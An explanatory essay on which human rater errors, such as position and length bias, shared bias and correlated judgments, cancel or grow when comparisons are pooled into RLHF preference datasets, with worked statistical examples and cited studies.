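# Which human judgment errors survive when raters' comparisons are pooled into preference datasets

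## How comparisons become a preference dataset, and what counts as an error

A preference dataset records which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged better, over many such comparisons. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these datasets to teach the models qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as clarity or tact. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first trains a reward model to give higher scores to the responses people chose, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well.

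Raters, the people who make the comparisons, sometimes get them wrong. Developers pool many judgments by averaging, by majority vote or by fitting one statistical model to all of them, hoping the result will be better than any single judgment. Pooling cancels some mistakes, leaves others in place and makes a few worse. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how the data are produced and a definition of "mistake" that works without an answer key.

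### From a prompt to a row of data

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, is a well-documented early case. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took most of their prompts from what customers had typed into an OpenAI test page, and hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. For each prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and each pair becomes a record containing the prompt, the preferred response and the other one. Raters also scored each response's quality from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts, but the reward model was trained only on the comparisons.

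Newer datasets more often show two responses at a time. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 such pairs for NVIDIA, each with responses from two different models. Raters either chose one of six grades, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", or marked neither response as valid, then explained their choice in a sentence or two. Three to five raters judged each pair. The researchers averaged the three grades closest to one another and rounded the result. They included pairs that rounded to zero in the public release but did not use them to train the reward model.

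Three to five raters per comparison is a high number. Most InstructGPT comparisons were each judged by one contractor, for reasons of cost. OpenAI's earlier project on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), also usually collected one judgment per comparison, because the researchers preferred more comparisons to more opinions on each. In datasets like these, judgments are pooled when the reward model is trained to fit thousands of single judgments about different pairs, rather than by a vote on each pair.

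Much of the information in raters' judgments is lost when their comparisons become a dataset. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, that developers have reduced even an eight-point scale to a binary label before training. Lambert adds that the "chosen" response is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Position* that widely used datasets rarely contain the same response rated twice by the same person, so most can't be used to check whether a rater is consistent.

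### Where human comparisons remain in use

Two cheaper signals now supplement human comparisons: AI feedback, in which a model does the comparing, and automatically checked rewards, in which a program runs the code or compares the final answer with a known solution. AI feedback changes whose errors matter but does not eliminate errors. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats it as replacing a person's choice probabilities with a model's, which carry the model's own biases. According to Lambert, the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown outside the companies that train them.

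Developers still use human comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists "preference selection" among the jobs that workers on outside platforms do for the company. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA reports running RLHF as a separate stage after training on automatically checked tasks. For the later models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it used the two methods side by side, then trained a specialised chat model mainly by RLHF, with data that included newly collected preferences.

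Developers also reuse old comparisons. The reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) was trained partly on HelpSteer3 data and partly on votes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots. *Rufus-Air* (2026) collected no human labels and used an existing open reward model, so it also inherited whatever errors were in that model's training data.

Wang and colleagues explain that people are still needed because a program can check a sum but not the pace or plot of a story. Human comparisons therefore matter most for judgments that are hardest to mark right or wrong.

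### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models rest on a formula that Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course accompanying the book, traces to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each response has a score, and only the difference between the two scores matters. Write d for that difference, the quality gap. Then

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B.

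Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap, d, is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 0.5 gives 62% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. d is measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that A wins divided by the chance that B wins. In this example, that is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

Training uses the formula to infer scores from the recorded choices. For each row, the developer computes the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model scores A one point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Over many rows, training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The procedure cannot distinguish a choice made for a good reason from one made because A was on the left.

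### Adding the errors

To describe mistakes, the formula needs more terms:

log-odds of choosing A = d + γs + βx + noise

Here d is the true quality gap between A and B, by whatever standard is in use. The variable s is +1 when A appears first and −1 when it appears second, so γ (gamma) measures how strongly position affects the rater's choice. The variable x is the difference between A and B in some feature that should not count, such as length, and β (beta) measures how strongly that feature affects the choice.

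Noise is error that varies unpredictably from one judgment to the next and has no consistent direction, for example because a rater is tired or skims a paragraph. (Even without the noise term, the formula gives only a probability, so some unpredictability is already built in.) Bias is error with a consistent direction, and both γs and βx are biases. Raters may differ in how biased they are, but the part of a bias they have in common is shared bias, and adding more such raters cannot remove it.

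If A is somewhat better than B, with d = 0.5, 62% of unbiased raters would choose A. Suppose B is 200 words longer, x is measured in hundreds of words, and β = 0.4. The length term is then 0.4 × (−2) = −0.8, the total falls to −0.3, and only 43% choose A. Most raters now choose the worse response, and adding more of the same raters would make that majority more certain. If there is also a position bias of γ = 0.3, A wins 50% of the time when it comes first and 35% when it comes second.

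Researchers can estimate these terms from real data. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) asked 94 people to rate pairs of responses to 100 prompts on a hidden 100-point scale, some in text and some in speech. They varied which response came first and included both order and length in one regression. Being presented second added about 2.6 points to a response's rating, and longer responses scored higher, especially in text. The regression predicts ratings, not choices, so its coefficients are not log-odds, but the structure is the same.

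### Three standards for an error

All of this assumes that d exists and that somebody knows which features should not count. There are at least three ways to make that assumption concrete.

One standard for error is external fact. If a response gives the wrong dose of a drug and the rater picks it as the more accurate of the two, the rater is wrong, regardless of taste. This standard is the clearest, but it applies to the fewest comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper from OpenAI, notes that its comparisons had no unambiguous ground truth, particularly when the two texts were similar.

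Another standard is the rater's own considered view, by which a click is an error if the rater would take it back after thinking longer or learning more. Lambert's lecture cites the economists Amartya Sen, who argued that choice and preference are different things, and Albert Hirschman, who observed that people have preferences about their own preferences. A person may pick the flattering answer and wish they hadn't. Considered views are hard to measure. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that its researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had talked over. Discussion may have brought out what each of them really thought, or some of them may have given way, and the figures cannot separate the two.

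The last is consistency under changes that should not affect the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues test whether a preference is genuine by checking whether equivalent questions get equivalent answers. One participant in the data they examined scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which suggests the participant had no settled preference.

The consistency standard can reveal order effects without any theory of what makes a response good. Suppose a rater picks A when A is on the left and B when B is on the left. Since the responses haven't changed, at least one of the choices must be wrong about which is better. In the error model, swapping the positions changes s from +1 to −1 and nothing else, so the log-odds change by exactly 2γ. A researcher can therefore measure γ without knowing d.

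Anchors cause errors in the same way. An anchor is a value, label or example that the rater sees before judging and that pulls the judgment toward it. A rater who scores the same response higher after seeing a suggested score of 80 than after seeing one of 40 is making an error, because the response is no better. Framing is the effect of the wording, instructions and criterion under which a comparison is made, and it is not always an error. Two wordings that mean the same thing should produce the same choice, but a different criterion can justify a different choice. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so a rater who reversed a choice between the two would have been following instructions.

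A rater who prefers longer answers, by contrast, will probably choose them in either position and on any day, and so passes every consistency check. Swapping positions reveals the sum d + βx but can't separate the two terms. Whether length belongs in d or in βx depends on what the comparison is for. A reader who wants detail has good reason to choose the longer answer, while a rater who takes length as a sign of effort might disown the choice on reflection.

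Sometimes the instructions to raters settle whether a preference counts as an error. The summary project's guidelines listed concision among the marks of a good summary, so raters were meant to consider length. Instructions can also lead to errors. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward "epistemic humility", and later suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged its answers to simple questions. They classed the hedging as a mistake even though the raters had followed their instructions.

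### How often raters agree

Because the correct answer often can't be established, developers tend to report how often raters agree. Two people choosing at random would agree on half of all two-way comparisons. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports and agreed 71.4% of the time. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found about 63% agreement between its researchers and its raters. In *AttuneBench* (2026), three raters judging emotional conversations averaged 57.6% agreement, and one pair of them agreed no more often than chance.

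Many researchers instead report kappa (κ), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For the research reports, κ was (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.43. It was higher for law (0.50) than for the arts (0.35).

Some of the disagreement between raters comes from how the question is asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall verdict, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when those were separate questions. Some also comes from individual raters' inconsistency. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. This small sample suggests that raters contradict their own earlier choices about as often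 as they disagree with each other.

These rates don't measure accuracy, and a model can match an individual expert more often than two experts match each other. If each expert picks the favoured response with probability p, two experts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 71.4% agreement corresponds to a p of about 0.83. A model that always picked the favoured response would then match an individual expert about 83% of the time. The study of research reports calls 71.4% a practical upper bound for any model trained on its labels, which therefore seems too strict.

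The same formula shows that raters can agree often even when their agreement carries no information about quality. Suppose two responses are equally good but one is longer, and the raters' shared preference for length adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing it. Each rater then picks the longer response 88% of the time, so any two raters agree 79% of the time, more than in any of the studies above. Unbiased raters comparing responses with a real quality gap of 1 in log-odds would agree only 61% of the time.

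Developers can also raise agreement by discarding data on which raters disagree. In the raw answers behind *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), weighted κ, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept the three most similar answers to each pair and dropped the pairs whose remaining answers were still far apart. This filtering added no information about which responses were better. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference after similar filtering, though they also credit stricter recruitment. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), the vendor went further and removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others. By contrast, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a κ of 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per pair, and finds real splits over which response was better in about 39% of the pairs.

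Dropping outliers removes careless clicks, but it also removes the correct judgment when four raters miss a false claim and a fifth catches it. In the summary project, leaving out workers with poor agreement did not help the reward model, and attempts to filter the data generally made the model less accurate.

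## When pooling cancels errors and when it enlarges them

Whether pooled judgments are more accurate than individual ones depends on how the individual errors are related. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton described a contest at an English livestock show in which about 800 visitors guessed the weight of an ox. The ox weighed 1,198 pounds and the median guess was 1,207, as Dietrich and List recount in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026). The median was therefore off by 0.75%, far less than the average visitor's guess. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, 2022) reports that the mean guess had no error.

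The usual explanation is that some visitors guessed too high and others too low, so their errors cancelled. Pooling raters' comparisons can cancel only part of their error this way.

### The error of an average

Suppose k raters each estimate the quality gap d between two responses, as a number. Rater i's estimate is

estimate = d + b + uᵢ

Here b is the shared bias and uᵢ is the rest of rater i's error, including noise and any personal leanings. Across raters, u averages zero and has variance σ². The correlation between any two raters' u is ρ (rho). It is 0 if one rater's u doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if the two always match.

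The average of the k estimates is wrong by b plus the mean of the u's. Adding up k correlated errors gives a variance of kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ², and dividing by k² gives the variance of their mean. So

expected squared error of the average = b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Only the last part, (1 − ρ)/k, shrinks as raters are added. If b = 0.3, σ = 1 and the raters are independent (ρ = 0), the expected squared error is 1.09 for one rater, 0.19 for ten and 0.10 for a hundred, and it cannot fall below b², or 0.09. If ρ is instead 0.2, which many people would call a weak correlation, the error is 0.37 for ten raters and 0.30 for a hundred. It then cannot fall below 0.29, and 0.20 of that comes from the correlation.

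Shared bias (b) pushes raters the same way on every pair. Correlation (ρ) arises when something, such as an ambiguous prompt that most raters misread, pushes them together on one pair and perhaps the opposite way on the next. On a single pair, the two have the same effect. Arbuzov (2026) makes this point in *Decision System Engineering*, a general model of panels and committees, where noise that judges share would act exactly like a shared bias. Across the many pairs used to train a reward model, the effects of bias and correlation can differ.

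Pooling economic forecasts may cancel little of their error. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari analysed 15,455 forecasting contests, averaging 35 forecasters each, from a survey of professional economists by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. A randomly chosen forecaster was off by about 22%, the pooled forecast by about 20% and the contest's winner by about 15%. If the errors had been unbiased and independent, pooling 35 forecasts would have cut the error from 22% to roughly 4%. The forecasters therefore shared most of their error, presumably because they read the same data and missed the same surprises. The researchers suspect that Galton's ox is famous because people remember the cases where pooling worked.

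They also offer an argument that is weaker evidence than the gap between 20% and 4%. They reason that if errors cancel, the pool should do worse when the guesses are lopsided, yet they found almost no correlation (0.03) between lopsidedness and the pool's error. But lopsidedness is a poor measure of bias, because guesses can be spread evenly around the wrong number.

### How many independent raters a panel is worth

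The formula also gives a way to count raters. Setting the variance of the correlated average equal to σ²/n, the variance for n independent raters, and solving for n gives

effective number of raters = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Arbuzov considers twelve evaluators whose training is so similar that their biases correlate at 0.9. Pooling their judgments reduces bias about as much as pooling those of 1.1 independent evaluators (12/10.9). As the number of evaluators, k, grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so even a thousand of them would be equivalent to at most 1.11 independent evaluators. Their noise, which Arbuzov treats as independent, still averages out, falling to 0.29 of one evaluator's. The panel would therefore give nearly the same answer if asked again, but that answer would be almost as biased as one person's.

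*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to the "design effect" that Leslie Kish described in 1965 for survey sampling. A hundred interviews in one village give less information about a country than a hundred spread across it. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives the same formula for panels of experts and describes a 1978 paper by Robin Hogarth on how many experts are worth consulting when their opinions depend on one another. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), Clemen and Winkler found that the best precision obtainable from dependent sources tends to be "remarkably low".

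Nobody seems to have a value of ρ for the people who compare chatbot responses. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the correlation has not been directly measured, but gives reasons to expect one: raters often work for the same vendor, in the same region and under similar conditions. Five raters per pair are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones if ρ is 0.1, 2.3 if it is 0.3 and 1.7 if it is 0.5. In the paper's model, correlation leaves the average size of a bias unchanged and only makes it harder to estimate, so a low ρ would not show that raters are unbiased.

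*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI models as judges on items with known answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole test.

*RoPoLL* (2026) reports correlations among 13 AI judges of 0.49 on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 data and 0.71 on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. By the 1/ρ rule, a panel of these judges is worth at most about 2.0 independent judges on the HelpSteer data and 1.4 on UltraFeedback. These limits may be too low, because only the correlation between judges' errors limits the panel. The paper attributes the higher correlation to judges converging on similar scores, which can also happen when they all recognise the better response.

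### When a crowd beats one person

An average of ratings can have a large bias and still have a smaller squared error than the raters do on average. Suppose the true gap is 0 and two raters put it at 1 and 3. Their average is 2, with a squared error of 4, while their own squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. The difference of 1 is the variance of their estimates. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari state the general identity that the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their estimates. This holds for any set of numbers, so a report that pooled ratings beat the raters' average squared error shows only that the raters disagreed.

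Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, ask a harder question by comparing the crowd with one member drawn at random, where the draw may favour some members over others. For a fixed true value, their condition for the crowd to win comes down to

(bias of the average)² + variance of the average ≤ expected value of (bias² + variance) for the member drawn

If all raters have equal weight, the expected squared error of their average is never larger than that of one rater drawn at random with equal probability. But it can be larger than that of a rater chosen because they are known to be accurate. Suppose four raters share a bias of 0.8, a fifth has none, and all five have independent noise with a variance of 0.2. The average has a bias of 0.64, so its expected squared error is 0.41 + 0.04 = 0.45. The expected squared error is 0.71 for a rater picked at random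 and 0.20 for the unbiased rater.

The unbiased rater is hard to identify in advance, and Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude that some weighted average is almost always the safer choice unless the best member can be picked with certainty. They found that the crowd beat individuals even in a football-betting experiment whose participants shared a bias, though the crowd was not particularly accurate. Beating individual raters is not enough for a developer, who needs the pooled label to be right.

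They also found that a crowd does best when its members' errors are negatively correlated rather than independent, so that one person tends to overrate a response when another underrates it. With ρ = −0.5, two raters are equivalent to 2/(1 − 0.5), or four, independent ones. A less skilled rater with unusual errors can therefore improve a panel more than a skilled rater who makes the same errors as everyone else. This is another reason to be cautious about removing raters who often disagree with the rest, because some of them may make errors that offset the majority's.

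### What a majority vote does

Many datasets record a majority label, the answer most raters chose, instead of an average. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each voter independently has the same chance, above one half, of being right on a yes-or-no question, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as voters are added, with a probability that approaches certainty.

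The same reasoning runs backwards when each voter is more likely to be wrong:

| Raters voting | Majority wrong if each rater errs 40% of the time | Majority wrong if each rater errs 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 35% | 65% |
| 11 | 25% | 75% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

A modest shared bias can push raters' error rate above one half even when they are competent. In the earlier example of a better response that is 200 words shorter than its rival, a preference for length raised the share of raters choosing the worse one to 57%. A majority vote of three such raters would be wrong 61% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 would be wrong about 93% of the time.

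Real datasets contain both pairs that raters usually judge correctly and pairs that mislead them. Dietrich and List allow for this by assuming that people "tend" to be competent, meaning that situations that mislead them are less common than situations that help them to the same degree. Under that assumption, larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability levels off below 100%. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time on nine pairs in ten and 40% of the time on the tenth. One rater is right on 67% of all pairs, a majority vote of three on 74%, a vote of eleven on 85% and a vote of 101 on 90%. Further votes add almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining errors are on the misleading pairs. Accuracy on those pairs falls as votes are added, but a developer who checked only overall accuracy would miss this because the overall figure rises.

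Large majorities are also weaker evidence when raters' errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one item in 20 million. With an underlying correlation of 0.2, all 14 are wrong on about one item in 2,000, and with 0.5, about one in 66. The votes alone can't distinguish these items from the ones that all 14 get right.

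### Why the same bias can grow or shrink

In *Bias in Judgment*, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) reviewed experiments on whether groups are more biased than individuals. They found fewer than 30 studies, covering 15 biases, and no consistent pattern. Groups were more biased than individuals somewhat more often than the reverse, but for seven of the biases only one study made the key comparison. They therefore worked out theoretically how group and individual bias should compare.

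They distinguish three kinds of bias. A sin of imprecision is a departure from a standard that theory supplies, such as an even split between two equally good options. A sin of commission is using information that should be ignored, such as a defendant's looks. A sin of omission is ignoring information that should be used. In preference data, raters would commit the first by splitting unevenly between two equally good responses, the second by preferring whichever response came first, and the third by failing to notice an invented citation.

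Their analysis uses a model by the psychologist James Davis. It starts with the share of individuals who favour an option, computes the probability of each possible split in a group of a given size, and then applies a rule that turns each split into a decision. For groups that talk, researchers have to estimate this rule, and some version of "the majority wins" fits many tasks with no provable answer. For raters who vote without meeting, the label is the majority vote, so the calculation applies directly.

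Suppose a confident tone, which ought to be irrelevant, raises the share of raters choosing a response by ten points, and eleven raters vote. If the share rises from 45% to 55%, the response's chance of winning the vote rises from 36.7% to 63.3%, a gain of about 27 points. If the share rises from 80% to 90%, the chance of winning rises from 98.8% to almost 100%, a gain of only about one point. Kerr and colleagues make the same contrast between 45% versus 55% and 5% versus 15%.

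When raters are split almost evenly, a majority vote among eleven multiplies a small shift in their preferences by about 2.7. The multiplier is 1.5 for three raters and 1.9 for five, so the effect is present at the panel sizes developers use. Pairs of nearly equal quality are most exposed. A wrong label on any one of them matters little, since the responses are about equally good, but if the confident response wins most of these pairs, a reward model can learn that consistent pattern from the labels.

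In a 1990 mock-jury study by MacCoun, a defendant's looks changed the conviction rate by 12 points among individual jurors and by 18 points among four-person juries. In a 1978 study by Martin Kaplan and Lynn Miller, by contrast, jurors held a lawyer's obnoxious behaviour against that lawyer's side, but the effect disappeared after ten minutes of deliberation. Kaplan's explanation was that discussion focuses people on the evidence. Kerr and colleagues point out that the evidence in those trials was either strong or weak, so most jurors already leaned toward one verdict, and that majority rule alone would then shrink the bias even if no juror became fairer. By the same logic, a bias that doesn't show in the majority labels of lopsided pairs may reappear at full strength or more when the same raters judge close ones.

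The effect of pooling on imprecision is harder to predict because it depends on the standard. When there is one right answer, majority rule helps if most people have it and hurts if most do not. In *Propagation of individual bias through group judgment*, Bottom, Ladha and Miller (2002) found a similar pattern in experiments on reasoning from uncertain clues. Majority rule combined people's information well on some problems but did not reduce their bias on the hardest ones.

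Errors of omission are the simplest case. Pooling cannot supply information that none of the judgments contain. If raters choose the same way whether or not a response contains an invented citation, so will any vote among them. If one rater in five notices the citation, a vote will usually discard what that rater knows, whereas an average would give that rater's judgment a fifth of the weight.

Discussion lets the rater who noticed an error tell the others. Kerr and colleagues show that this helps when the correct answer can be demonstrated to everyone's satisfaction, as in simple arithmetic, but makes matters worse when the wrong answer is more persuasive. They cite a study by Tindale, Sheffey and Filkins of the conjunction error, which is thinking that two things together are more likely than one of them alone. Even when three members of a four-person group had avoided the error on their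 own, the group made it 58% of the time.

### Confidence follows the crowd

Another possible remedy is to give more weight to confident raters, such as those who call a response much better rather than slightly better. The psychologist Asher Koriat tested this idea on questions with known answers, and the results depended on the kind of question.

*When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015) describes earlier experiments in which people answered two-choice questions alone and rated their confidence. Koriat then grouped their responses into pairs and took the more confident person's answer to each question. On questions that most people get right, the selected answers were more accurate than those of the better member of each pair. They were less accurate than the worse member's answers on questions that most people get wrong, where taking the less confident answer worked best.

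Koriat argues that people answer a question by drawing a few clues from a stock they largely share with others of similar experience, and feel confident when the clues agree. On this account, confidence tracks how popular an answer is. Confidence looks like a sign of accuracy because the popular answer is correct on most questions. Only questions that lead most people to the wrong answer can show whether confidence tracks popularity or accuracy.

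The 2015 experiments let the pairs talk. In one, 80 students judged which of two irregular lines was longer. Koriat had chosen eight items that about 78% of earlier participants got right and eight that about 24% got right. The other experiment used true-or-false questions about geography. In both, discussion improved accuracy on items that most people got right and reduced it on items that most people got wrong. On the latter, it also made people more confident in their wrong answers.

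The finding comes from tasks about line lengths and geography, which are very different from judging an essay, and without an answer key nobody can tell which essays most people judge correctly. But it affects how to read some of the figures on agreement. Raters in one small sample repeated their "much better" choices more often than their "slightly better" ones, which suggests that strong preferences contain less noise, but not that they contain less bias. If raters share an attraction to a fluent but false answer, that bias may be strongest in the "much better" grades.

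### Keeping every vote

A developer with five votes on a pair can record only the winner or keep all five votes, which preserves the proportions. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains models to predict how a population's preferences are distributed. It proves that if m raters are drawn at random from a population in which a share p prefers response B, B's share of their votes equals p on average, with variance p(1 − p)/m. For five votes and p = 0.6, the typical error is 22 percentage points, so the votes on one pair give a poor estimate of p, but these errors cancel over thousands of pairs.

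Training on majority labels instead of individual votes exaggerates the raters' preferences. If 60% of raters prefer one response in each of many pairs, a Bradley–Terry model trained on individual votes would infer a gap of 0.41 in log-odds, which corresponds to 60%. With majority labels from five raters, the favoured response wins 68% of the time and the inferred gap is 0.77. The gap grows to 1.12 with eleven raters and almost 4 with 101, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed. Majority voting enlarges the gap whether it comes from quality or bias.

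Pooling can badly misrepresent opinion when people's preferences legitimately differ. If three-quarters of users prefer a brief answer and a quarter prefer a long one, individual votes will reflect that split, but the majority in a panel of eleven will pick the brief answer 97% of the time.

Keeping every vote leaves a bias at the size it had among the raters, so if 57% of them prefer the worse response, 57% of the votes will favor it. The proof also assumes that raters are drawn at random from the population of interest, and workers at one vendor are not a random sample of a chatbot's users. Majority labels have an advantage when the aim is only to know which response is better and most raters are usually right, because they remove noise. Individual votes are better for estimating how much better it is. Averaging graded answers, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3, falls between the two. A plain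 average keeps a bias at its original size, but dropping the grades furthest from the rest moves the result toward the majority's view.

Recording judgments as votes can shrink the measured gap between two responses even when raters' errors average to zero, an effect called attenuation. Suppose the true gap is 1, and raters' impressions are too high by 1.5 half of the time and too low by 1.5 the other half. If they recorded these impressions as numbers, they would write 2.5 and −0.5 equally often, and the average would be 1. If they only choose between the responses, the better one wins 92% of the time in the first case and 38% in the second, or 65% overall, which corresponds to a gap of 0.62. The gap shrinks because, past a certain point, an error in favour of the better response adds few votes, while an equal error against it removes many. The better response still comes out ahead, but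 with more votes the estimate would settle at 0.62 rather than 1.

### Telling in advance which errors will cancel

Most of the theory above concerns several people judging one thing. When each pair has a single judgment, the pooling happens across pairs instead, and different errors matter. Suppose five raters all see response A on the left and all lean toward the left. Their errors on that pair are perfectly correlated, so a vote among the five won't remove them. But if the order is random from pair to pair, the lean favours the better response in some pairs and the worse one in others. It then cancels across pairs for a reward model trained only on the text, because the text doesn't show which response was on the left.

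Judging a pair in both orders cancels a judge's position bias, because the two orders produce errors of opposite sign. Davis-Stober and colleagues found this kind of negative correlation to be ideal. A bias toward long answers remains, because swapping the order doesn't change the length of either answer. Arbuzov lists this contrast among the patterns the model explains.

So the fate of an error depends mainly on what its direction is tied to:

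- An error cancels, given enough judgments, if its direction is unrelated to what the responses contain.
- It cancels at the cost of attenuation if it also blurs individual choices, so that the right response still wins but by too little.
- It survives if its direction follows the content of the responses, or if it is the same for everyone and never reverses. A majority vote can then make it larger, and so can training.

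Whether an error survives pooling depends on how the dataset was collected as well as on the raters. If raters tend to favor the first response they see, pooling cancels that bias when the order is random. But if a developer always shows the new model's response first, the same bias becomes a consistent preference for the new model and survives pooling.

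## What choosing between two responses removes and what it adds

A strict rater might give an adequate response 3 out of 7 while a generous one gives it 5, even if they think equally well of it. When one rater compares two responses, their severity applies to both, so it cancels out before any judgments are pooled. But choosing also changes what people pay attention to, and all raters can share those changes.

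### Why severity cancels

Write q for a response's quality and cᵢ for the severity of rater i, the number of points that rater takes off everything. Leaving out noise, the rater's scores for responses A and B differ by

(q_A − cᵢ) − (q_B − cᵢ) = q_A − q_B

The severity term has gone. If different raters score the two responses, it stays:

average score of A − average score of B = (q_A − q_B) − (average severity of A's raters − average severity of B's raters)

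Suppose response A deserves a 5 and response B a 4, but A's raters take off 1.5 points and B's raters add 0.5. A then averages 3.5 and B 4.5, so the worse response scores higher, and hiring more raters from the same two groups won't help. Assigning raters at random turns differences in their severity into noise, which shrinks slowly as raters are added. If severity varies between raters by about 1 point and three raters score each response, it typically shifts the difference between the two averages by 0.8 points. This error disappears when the same three raters score both responses, because each rater's severity affects both scores equally.

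Raters can differ widely in severity. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for responses by Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. The human raters gave many responses a 7, while GPT-3.5, used as an AI rater, did so less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two sets of scores in one dataset would favour the responses that people happened to rate.

Some of the apparent unreliability in scores may therefore come from differences in raters' severity. Broukhim and colleagues found that one person's scores for text responses had a reliability of 0.24, where 1 is perfect, and that averaging about nine people's scores raised it to 0.74. Their measure counts differences in severity as error, so subtracting a rater's score for one response from the same rater's score for another should remove some of the error.

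Other differences between raters survive the subtraction. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which each rater has a multiplier, m, that measures how sharply they tell responses apart:

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(q_A − q_B)))

The formula needs no term for severity, because it would cancel. Severity about a particular topic cancels too, since a rater who is hard on every answer about tax law is equally hard on both responses to a tax question. Differences in m survive. With a quality gap of 0.5, a rater whose m is 2 picks the better response 73% of the time, and one whose m is 0.5 picks it 56% of the time. A dislike that applies to only one of the responses also survives. For example, if only one response has a bulleted list, a rater who is hard on lists penalises only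 that response.

### Choosing and pricing

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people may choose one option but put a higher value on the other. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. One bet in each pair was safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was risky, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two were worth about the same on average. Students first chose a bet from each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

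The students chose the safe bet 51% of the time but priced it higher only about 12% of the time. When they had chosen the safe bet, they later asked more for the risky one 83% of the time. When they had chosen the risky bet, they made the opposite reversal only 6% of the time, so careless answers can't explain the pattern. Indifference can't either, since the students who reversed had reported preferences just as strong as those of the students who didn't. In a smaller experiment, 14 students played for real money, and the reversal rate was still 56%. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

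Their explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward for the odds and possible losses. People making a choice have no such starting point. Tversky's broader "compatibility hypothesis" is that a feature counts for more when it resembles the scale on which people answer, as a prize does when people answer with a price, since both are in dollars.

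Pooling more students' answers would not remove the gap between choosing bets and pricing them. But the gap may be narrower for AI responses, because raters score them rather than price them. Lichtenstein and Slovic had found earlier that ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like choices, depend mainly on the odds.

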